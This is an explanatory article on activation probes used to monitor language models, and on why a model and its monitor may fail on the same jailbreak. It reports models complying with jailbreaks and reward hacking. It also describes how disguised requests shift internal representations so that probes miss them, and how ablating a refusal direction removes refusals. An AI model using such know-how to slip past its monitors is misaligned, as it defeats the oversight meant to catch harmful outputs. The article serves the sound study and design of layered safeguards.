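# Correlated failures when an AI system is monitored through its own internal representations

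## What activation probes are and what a shared failure means

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes while processing text, and raises an alarm when they resemble the numbers the model computes on harmful or dishonest text. AI developers use probes as monitors, which run alongside a model and flag requests or answers that may need blocking. Most other monitors process the text itself, usually with a second language model. A probe has access to the text only through the monitored model's processing of it. If a cleverly worded request leads the model to treat something dangerous as routine, the probe's input may already contain that mistake, and the model and the probe may both fail on the same request. This risk has become more pressing because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release,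 reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using information from the tokens before it. The model uses the final layer's vector for the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

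The model's activations are the vectors it computes at each layer for each token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 8,000 vectors, or about 65 million numbers. These numbers aren't labeled with what they represent, but some properties of a text correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations. Vectors from texts with the property tend to lie further along that direction than vectors from texts without it. A simple classifier can find such a direction from examples.

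### How a linear probe works

Training a probe starts with labelled examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted to detect conversations in which a model's answer could do substantial harm. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes examples, then removed the ambiguous ones and those whose label could be guessed from words such as "minor" or "trivial", since a probe could otherwise learn little more than vocabulary. They ran the remaining texts through Llama-3.3-70B and kept the activations from layer 31, where an early probe trained on part of the data had done well on the rest.

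A linear probe has one learned weight for each number in the activation vector. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, define the version that averages over tokens as

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

Here $S$ is a text of $n$ tokens, $x_j$ is the activation vector of token $j$ at the chosen layer, and $w$ is the vector of weights. The product $w^\top x_j$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the token a single score. The formula then takes the mean of the token scores. A sigmoid function squeezes that mean, plus a learned constant $b$, into a number between 0 and 1:

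$$p(S) = \sigma(f(S) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 on the positive examples and close to 0 on the rest. The language model does not change. The developer then sets a threshold, and the probe raises an alarm whenever $p$ exceeds it.

Taking the mean is only one way to pool token scores, and it has an obvious weakness. A harmful passage of 50 tokens inside a document of 10,000 makes up half a percent of the average. Taking the maximum instead lets the highest-scoring token decide, so length no longer dilutes the signal, but one stray token can set off the alarm. An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It has two weight vectors, $q$ for importance and $v$ for content, and computes a weighted average:

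$$f(S) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\, v^\top x_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q^\top x_j}}{\sum_k e^{q^\top x_k}}$$

No method works best in every setting. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results with attention, the mean and a related weighted average. Reading only the last token consistently gave them poor results, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes raised too many alarms on long inputs, and they got better results on those inputs by taking a maximum.

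A probe that has to interrupt an answer partway through is also harder to train, because its training labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would pull the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although the opening is harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by giving most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so the probe could still score the opening low. They also averaged scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that an isolated spike would not stop a harmless answer.

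### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Suppose a probe scores nine requests. The four harmful ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags three of the four harmful requests, so its recall (the share of harmful requests it flags) is 75% and its miss rate (the share it does not flag) is 25%. It also flags one of the five harmless requests, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lowers recall to 50%.

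AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The nine requests form 20 harmful–harmless pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85.

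A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at a usable false positive rate. The attention probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained averaged above 0.95 on their development data, but on their test data the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. The best language-model monitor they tried caught 55%. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including those that produce too many false positives for any service. Even a 1% false positive rate means 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless requests, and Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to refuse just 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Recall at a fixed, low false positive rate is therefore a more informative measure of a safeguard, and a comparison between two monitors is of little use unless both operate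 at the same rate.

### Why developers use probes

The main reason to use probes is cost. Kramár and colleagues point out that running a second language model over every conversation could double the cost if that model is about as capable as the first. A probe avoids nearly all of that added cost because the monitored model has already computed the activations to answer.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377 thousand arithmetic operations per token, while a pass through the separate, much smaller Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion. The probe estimate counts one multiplication and one addition per activation and assumes 46 layers with vectors of 4,096 numbers. McKenzie and colleagues list the same model with 62 layers and vectors of 5,376, and that correction would raise the probe's total to about 667 thousand. On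 either count, the probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the operations that the smaller model does.

A probe takes so little computation that it can run on all traffic and pass doubtful cases to a monitor that uses more, an arrangement known as a cascade. Anthropic says its cascade adds about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for its earlier classifiers. Google has put probes into Gemini.

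Probes have also become more attractive as models have become more capable, because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less text to monitor. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as a reason Anthropic's interpretability researchers now consider monitoring activations more urgent. However, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI that draws on interviews with 25 experts, call techniques that examine a model's internals a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

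### Three degrees of separation

Monitors differ in how much they share with the model they check. A probe is a self-derived monitor. It shares the model's computation because it takes the model's own activations as input, so anything in a request that distorts those activations also distorts the probe's input. Some designs share slightly less. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a copy of the model's final layer as a detector and shared the rest of the model's computation. That detector beat standalone classifiers a quarter of the model's size, while linear probes only matched a classifier 2% of the model's size.

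A developer can also prompt the same model to classify the text in a separate run. McKenzie and colleagues prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the model they were probing, to judge whether a conversation was high-stakes, and Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify requests addressed to that same model. The model has the same knowledge and gaps in both runs, but its activations differ because the request arrives in the second run as material to classify instead of an instruction to carry out.

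In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how much a monitor loses when it works from a rerun of a model instead of the original run. They trained monitors to predict whether a hint from the user, or an instruction planted in a tool's output, had changed the model's answer. Some monitors used the original run. Others used a rerun of the same model on a paraphrase, on the same text repackaged as a single message, or on the same conversation with an added system prompt. The original run gave the best results in every setting, but its lead over the strongest alternative was at most 0.014 AUROC. On this task, at least, a rerun preserves most of the information a monitor can use. However, the questions had only two possible answers, and the experiment did not test jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to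 do what its developers trained it to refuse.

A monitor is most separate from the model it guards when it is built from a different model. To guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic fine-tuned a classifier from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Like the rerun, this classifier is a separate monitor that reads the text in its own computation, but it also has different weights from the model it guards. A probe and a classifier with different weights can still make the same mistakes. In one experiment in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe and the separate classifiers learned from the same exchanges, and the probe's labels came from a classifier fine-tuned from the model the probe was reading. Errors in the shared data could affect all of them. Some requests are also hard to interpret, such as when an attacker replaces the names of chemicals with a private code, and any monitor can misread them.

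### Four outcomes, and what to expect

When a model receives a request it should refuse, it may or may not comply, and the monitor may or may not raise an alarm.

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Model complies** | The monitor catches the model's failure | Shared failure: neither safeguard works |
| **Model refuses** | Both safeguards work | The monitor misses the request, but the refusal prevents harm |

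If "misbehaves" replaces "complies", the same table also covers mistakes that no attacker provoked, such as a false answer or a bad action by an AI agent. A shared failure is then any input on which the model misbehaves and the monitor raises no alarm.

Monitors with the same overall recall can share different numbers of failures with the model. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model complies with 100 and the probe misses 100, for a recall of 90%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, about 10 requests get past both the model and the probe. If the probe misses exactly the requests the model complies with, all 100 get past both, and the probe adds no protection. If it misses only requests the model refuses, none get past both. The coincident-failure ratio is the actual number of shared failures divided by the number expected under independence, and in this example it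 can range from 0 to 10.

There are reasons to expect a high ratio from probes. A jailbreak may work by changing how the model represents the request, so that a question about a weapon produces activations much like those of a question about fiction or chemistry homework. A probe that learned to separate harmful from harmless activations would then classify the request as harmless, for the same reason that the model answered it. Jordan Taylor, lead author of *Loss of Oversight*, expresses the related personal view that problems the model itself is unaware of are usually much harder to catch. One of Taylor's examples is the isolated backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger. Taylor's remark is about oversight in general and includes no failure rates for probes.

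A probe might instead succeed where the model fails, because a model can represent something without acting on it. A model may encode that a request is harmful and still comply, because the jailbreak interfered with whatever normally turns that information into a refusal. A probe on a middle layer could then read the intact signal and catch the harmful request. Something like this seems to happen with reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task by means its designers did not intend. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the behaviour, and built probes that detect it. But a model that cheats on a test differs from one that has misread a disguised request, so probes that can detect the first will not necessarily detect the second.

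Both expectations could hold, for different attacks or even for different layers of one model. Not every shared failure comes from the shared computation, however. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. A probe can also miss a harmful passage because of how it pools its scores, even when the activations for that passage carry a strong signal. If a long jailbreak gets past both the model and the probe, the probe may have missed it because of its training or pooling, and a better probe on the same activations might have caught it.

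## How to measure whether two safeguards fail together

Since a refusal already stops the other attacks, the number to measure is the monitor's miss rate on the attacks that fool the model. Let $M$ be the event that an attack fools the model and $D$ the event that the monitor raises no alarm. The miss rate among attacks that fool the model is

$$P(D \mid M) = \frac{P(M \text{ and } D)}{P(M)}$$

The coincident-failure ratio divides this by the monitor's miss rate on all attacks:

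$$R = \frac{P(D \mid M)}{P(D)} = \frac{P(M \text{ and } D)}{P(M)\,P(D)}$$

At a ratio of 1, the monitor does no worse on attacks that fool the model than on attacks in general.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 attacks, and 100 fool the model while a probe misses 50. If the failures were independent, the probe would be expected to miss 5% of the 100 attacks that fool the model, or 5 attacks. If it actually misses 40 of them, there are 8 times as many shared failures as expected, and 4% of all attacks get past both safeguards instead of 0.5%. A separate monitor that misses 100 attacks, twice as many as the probe, but fails independently of the model would let only about 1% through.

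| | Probe | Separate monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed, out of 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Recall on all attacks | 95% | 90% |
| Shared failures under independence | 5 | 10 |
| Actual shared failures | 40 | 10 |
| Coincident-failure ratio | 8 | 1 |
| Miss rate on attacks that fool the model | 40% | 10% |

The probe has the better recall, yet it lets through four times as many successful attacks.

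Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, defines nearly the same ratio for software that one AI system writes and another checks. It divides the rate at which flaws escape both systems by the product of the builder's flaw rate and the checker's miss rate. The difference is that Ghanem measures the miss rate on flaws planted independently of the builder, because a checker can only miss a flaw that exists. For jailbreaks, one set of attacks supplies all three rates without this step, because every attack gives the monitor something to catch, whether or not the model complies. But a probe for false answers can only miss an answer that is false, so its miss rate on the model's own errors needs a comparison set of errors from elsewhere.

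The ratio $R$ also has a ceiling of 1 divided by the larger of the two failure rates, because shared failures can't outnumber the failures of either safeguard. In the worked example the ceiling is 10. If attacks fool the model three-quarters of the time, the ceiling is only 1.33, and a ratio close to 1 is then weak evidence about whether the monitor is any good.

The ratio can mislead when it is reported alone. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested 800 attack prompts on Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, and on seven safeguards around it. The prompts fooled the unprotected model 73.5% of the time. A probe on a middle layer blocked 30 of the 800, while a guard model, which is a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters, blocked 786. From these counts, the ratio is about 1.0 for the probe and 1.1 for the guard model, but the probe missed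 97% of the attacks that fooled Vicuna and the guard model missed 2%. The ratio measures dependence, so a monitor that almost never raises an alarm gets a ratio near 1 even though it catches almost nothing.

### Why safeguards built apart still fail together

Two safeguards can have a high ratio without sharing any computation. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that attack $x$ fools the model and $b(x)$ the probability that the monitor misses it. Assume that nothing links the two outcomes except the attack itself, so that for any given $x$ they are independent. The chance that both fail on $x$ is then $a(x)b(x)$, and the joint failure rate is the average of that product over all attacks, $E[ab]$. Covariance is by definition $E[ab] - E[a]E[b]$, so

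$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[a]\,E[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

The first term is the rate at which both safeguards would fail if their failures were independent. The second term is positive when attacks that are hard for one safeguard tend to be hard for the other.

The second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy to stop, and each safeguard fails on 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each safeguard fails on half of them. Each safeguard fails on 5.9% of attacks overall, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.35%. The true joint rate is $0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.5^2$, or 2.5%, which is about 7 times the product.

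A probe's ratio of 7 is therefore not by itself evidence that shared activations cause shared failures. A better test is to run a separate monitor on the same attacks at the same false positive rate. Hard attacks raise the ratio of both monitors, so if the probe's ratio is well above the separate monitor's, the probe is more likely to be failing because of what it shares with the model. A probe that reads the model's answer as well as the request may also break the formula's assumption, because the same randomly sampled answer determines both whether the model misbehaved and what the probe receives.

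The argument comes from software engineering. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered programs that different people write to one specification. They defined $\theta(x)$ as the share of programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. For two programs drawn at random from that population, $a$ and $b$ are both $\theta$, and the covariance becomes a variance:

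$$P(\text{both fail}) = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance of $\theta$ is never negative, and it is zero only if $\theta$ is constant. So even programs written by people who never meet will fail independently only if every input is equally difficult.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. The functions $a$ and $b$ can then differ, and the covariance can be negative, which means the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed's block rates on Vicuna include an example. A filter that flags improbable text blocked every attack with an appended nonsense string but none of the plainly worded harmful requests. The middle-layer probe blocked 22% of the nonsense-string attacks and 89% of the plain requests.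 On an equal mix, the filter would miss 50% and the probe 44.5%, so independence would give a joint miss rate of 22%. The actual joint rate would be 5.5%, because only the few plain requests that the probe misses would pass both.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

By the 1980s, engineers were relying on separately written programs for safety. The flap control of the Airbus A310 ran two such programs and disconnected if their outputs diverged. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another,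 and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that if the programs had failed independently, there would have been joint failures on only about 126 inputs, about a tenth as many.

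Some pairs were far worse than that. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

The shared faults were mostly subtle mathematical errors. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of all faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, but they also raised the possibility that testing removes the unusual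 faults and leaves the common ones. Similarly, if a developer trains both an AI model and its monitor against all known jailbreaks, the attacks that still work may be disproportionately those that defeat both.

The experiment used short programs for a single problem, written mostly by people with less than a year of programming work outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other programs. Proponents of the technique criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

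Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. It again found substantial joint failure, much of it where the specification was hard or ambiguous. But a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the benefit expected from independent failures is achieved when programs vote. With five programs from different models, according to Ghanem, it was less than half.

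### Language models make many of the same mistakes

A monitor built from a different model won't fail independently of the model it monitors if language models tend to err on the same inputs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong on a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where guessing would give 33%, and 42% on the other, where guessing would give 13%. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that the models are wrong for similar reasons, but the percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not joint failure rates.

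Comparing models across a whole test requires a correction for chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. An existing measure called error consistency removes this baseline:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that independence would give. In the worked example, the model and the probe both fail on 40 attacks and both succeed on 890, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 93%. Independence would already give 86%, so $k$ is 0.5.

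Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this into a measure they call CAPA. It has the same form, but $c_{\text{obs}}$ becomes the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each sampled from its own probabilities:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q}\,\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\,p_2(o \mid x)$$

The sums run over the questions $x$ in the test $Q$ and each question's answer options $o$. Two different wrong answers now count as disagreement, and a model that is nearly undecided between two answers counts as partly agreeing with each. The baseline $c_{\text{exp}}$ changes to match by assuming that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 corresponds to independent models.

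Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose. They also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers corrected for accuracy. This is a concern for any monitor built from a model closely related to the one it monitors. However, the similarity scores come only from multiple-choice questions, and the study shows only a correlation.

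Studies from 2026 found the same pattern in newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would give fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation between judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, into an effective number of independent votes:

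$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between the errors of frontier models and small open models was only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so a developer who used one would get a more independent but less accurate monitor.

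Of these studies, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) is the closest to monitoring. It tested safeguards that review an AI agent's actions before they run. On 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked, two language-model judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both judges would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, a ratio of 4.7. Yang also tested a list of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text. The rules missed 13.4%, and the rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, slightly less than independence would give. Seven joint misses are too few to establish independence, and the rules missed 53% of a set of cloud-computing actions outside their intended coverage. Still, the results suggest that how a safeguard works matters more for independence than which company built it. They also suggest that the worked example's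 ratio of exactly 1 for the separate monitor is an idealisation if that monitor is another language model.

Researchers have not settled how much of this correlation comes from hard inputs and how much from flaws that models share. Kohli attributes only 7% of the judges' shortfall to difficulty, and Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation between frontier models on their main test. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the adjustment removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards on Vicuna but 34% on a model with stronger safety training. Yang's estimates ranged from 32% to 62% on the same data, depending on which other safeguards were used to measure difficulty and how misses were counted. Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how difficulty was measured. Kohli used disagreement among human annotators, but a question can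 be easy for people and hard for every language model.

### What recall and rank correlation leave out

Developers usually report each monitor's recall separately, but those figures don't determine the joint miss rate, and higher recall may not improve protection. In the worked example, 10 of the probe's 50 misses are attacks that the model refuses. A new version that also caught those 10 would raise recall from 95% to 96% but let through as many successful attacks as before.

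Yang found that adding rules for cloud services cut the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, if referrals to a human count as misses. But when Yang combined the rule list with any three of the four judges, the added rules stopped no further actions, because the judges already caught the same ones. A crude blocklist that missed 86% of harmful actions on its own still caught a few that three judges had let through.

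Rank correlation is another common statistic. It measures whether two monitors put the same inputs in the same order, from least to most suspicious. But misses happen only at the bottom of that order, and rank correlation gives weight to all of it. Suppose ten attacks have these ranks, where 1 is the least suspicious, and every monitor misses the two attacks it ranks lowest:

| Monitor | Ranks of the ten attacks | Rank correlation with the probe | Misses shared with the probe |
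|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | | |
| Monitor A | 3, 4, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.90 | 0 of 2 |
| Monitor B | 1, 2, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 | −0.02 | 2 of 2 |

Monitor A ranks the attacks in almost the same order as the probe, yet it catches both of the attacks the probe misses. Monitor B catches neither, although its ranking has essentially no correlation with the probe's. Rank correlations, such as those Anthropic reports between its probes and its separate classifiers, therefore don't determine how often two safeguards miss the same attack.

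A correlation between outcomes is more useful than one between scores. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates of two safeguards and $\phi$ is the correlation between their failures, recorded as 0 or 1 on each input, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Alotaibi and Ahmed base their analysis on this identity. In the worked example, $\phi$ is 0.54, which together with the two failure rates gives the 4% joint rate.

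### How the ratio changes with the threshold and the attacks

The ratio depends on the probe's threshold. Suppose the developer in the worked example makes the probe more sensitive, so that it misses 20 attacks instead of 50, and all 20 also fool the model. Independence would give 2 shared failures, so the ratio rises from 8 to 10. Yet the share of attacks that get through falls from 4% to 2%, though false positives increase. Because the ratio can rise even when protection improves, a comparison of monitors should include the joint failure rate as well as the ratio.

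The measured correlation also depends on what counts as an alarm. One of Yang's judges often referred actions to a human instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't. The correlation between its errors and those of the other judges was 0.15 to 0.25 under the first count and at least 0.33 under the second.

Changing the mix of attacks can reverse the result even when the safeguards stay the same. The text filter and the middle-layer probe from Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests have a ratio of about 0.25 on an equal mix of nonsense-string attacks and plain requests. Both safeguards missed all 100 fluently worded attacks, and replacing the plain requests with these attacks raises the ratio to 1.12.

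The two safeguards must also face the same prompts. Some studies attack each safeguard separately and record which harmful requests eventually succeed against each. This measures whether the same requests are vulnerable, although the prompts that succeed may be different. Alotaibi and Ahmed used this method and found correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between safeguards other than the guard model. But when they repeated the attack on the unprotected model, the average correlation between the successes of two runs was 0.62. Most of the apparent overlap would therefore have appeared without any safeguards.

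Separate tests also overestimated how well the safeguards would work together. Based on the individual results, a stack of six safeguards without the guard model should have let through 47% of harmful requests, but 57% succeeded when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the whole stack. Attackers who tailor their inputs to the defences can change the joint rate again, so a ratio from a fixed set of attacks does not set an upper limit on what they can achieve.

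The ratio is also harder to estimate for models that resist most attacks, because there are few failures to count. If attacks fool a model 1% of the time, a monitor misses 1% of attacks, and the two fail independently, both should fail on about one attack in 10,000. Alotaibi and Ahmed had this problem with Llama-2-7b-chat, which the attack fooled on only about 15 of 100 requests. The correlation between repeated runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, depending on which two runs they compared. After two runs, no pair of safeguards exceeded the baseline correlation, but a third run lowered the baseline enough that eight pairs did.

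## What successful jailbreaks change inside a model

A jailbreak might cause the model to represent a harmful request as harmless, in which case a harmfulness probe would fail along with the model. It might instead suppress only the refusal, leaving the probe working. Researchers have found evidence for both, mostly by measuring activations along two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal.

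### Finding a direction and testing it

The usual way to find a direction is a difference of means. Researchers run a model on prompts that have some property and on prompts that lack it, and record the activations at one layer and one token. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, a study from Microsoft and two Chinese universities, define the direction as

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}}{\lVert \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-} \rVert}$$

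Here $\bar h_{+}$ is the mean activation vector of the prompts with the property, and $\bar h_{-}$ is the mean of the others. Dividing by the length of the difference gives $v$ a length of 1. Suppose each activation vector had only two numbers, and harmful prompts averaged (5, 2) while harmless ones averaged (1, 5). The difference is (4, −3), its length is 5, and $v$ is (0.8, −0.6). The harmful mean then lies at 2.8 along $v$ and the harmless mean at −2.2. A new prompt with activations (4, 1) lies at 2.6, close to the harmful mean. A direction found this way can serve as the weight vector of a linear probe.

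Chua and colleagues computed two different directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests by using different tokens. A chat model receives each user message inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the message. The harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the message, and the refusal direction comes from the end of the template, just before the answer begins.

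A direction that separates two sets of prompts may still have no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations while the model runs. They can steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, or ablate the direction by removing the activations' component along it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

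Kumar and Ahuja (2026) note in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* that steering does nothing if the multiple of the steering vector is too small, and that too large a multiple pushes the activations outside their normal range and can produce nonsense. They prefer activation patching, which replaces some of the activations from one prompt with those from another, so the new values are ones the model really computes.

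### The case that jailbreaks disguise harm

The first account dates from June 2024, when *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) circulated as a preprint. It found that different kinds of jailbreak change activations in similar ways and that effective ones weaken the harmfulness signal. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) placed jailbreak prompts along the line from the cluster of harmful prompts to the cluster of harmless ones. Prompts closer to the harmless cluster had a higher ratio of successes to failures. Comparing successes with failures shows that the shift is associated with whether a jailbreak works, which a plot of successful jailbreaks alone can't show.

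In *JailbreakLens* (November 2024), He, Xu and colleagues tested seven jailbreak methods on five models and concluded that jailbreaks deceive a model by shifting its representations of harmful requests towards the cluster of safe ones.

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the later version of that work, reports more mixed results. The researchers trained probes to separate harmful from safe prompts at each layer of five Llama and Vicuna models, then applied them to jailbreaks. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. In the last ten, the result depended on the attack. In Llama-2-7b, the probes still classified attacks built on fixed rules or templates as safe, but classified two methods that refine a prompt over many rounds as harmful. The paper also reports that some successful attacks stay close to the cluster of harmful prompts. The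 early-layer result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Llama-2-7b probes approached 99% accuracy on ordinary prompts only from about layer 10.

These probes also may not have measured harmfulness. They used the activations of the last token in the prompt. When He and colleagues translated the probes' directions into words, two of the three types of probe gave "Sure" and "certain" at one end and "cannot" and "Sorry" at the other. A "safe" classification may therefore mean only that the model was about to comply, which both accounts would predict for a successful jailbreak. Both would also predict the finding in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) that jailbreaks make the last token's activations less similar to the refusal direction.

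### The case that jailbreaks suppress refusal

The second account builds on earlier work. According to Kumar and Ahuja, Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that in 90% of successful jailbreaks, the model accurately represented the request as harmful but still didn't refuse. That study covered only Vicuna and two types of jailbreak.

The most detailed evidence comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Models usually refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so activations that appear to represent harmfulness may instead represent an upcoming refusal. To distinguish the two, Zhao and colleagues collected plainly worded instructions that models had handled wrongly. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for harmful instructions that a model had accepted were closer to those for harmful instructions it had refused,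 but at the last token of the template that follows, they were closer to those for harmless instructions it had accepted. The last instruction token thus seems to encode whether the request is harmful, and the last template token how the model will respond. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

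Steering with either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another way to tell whether the directions do different things. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. When the request was harmless, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". A direction that only promoted refusal would not have produced an affirmative word, so this is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does something else.

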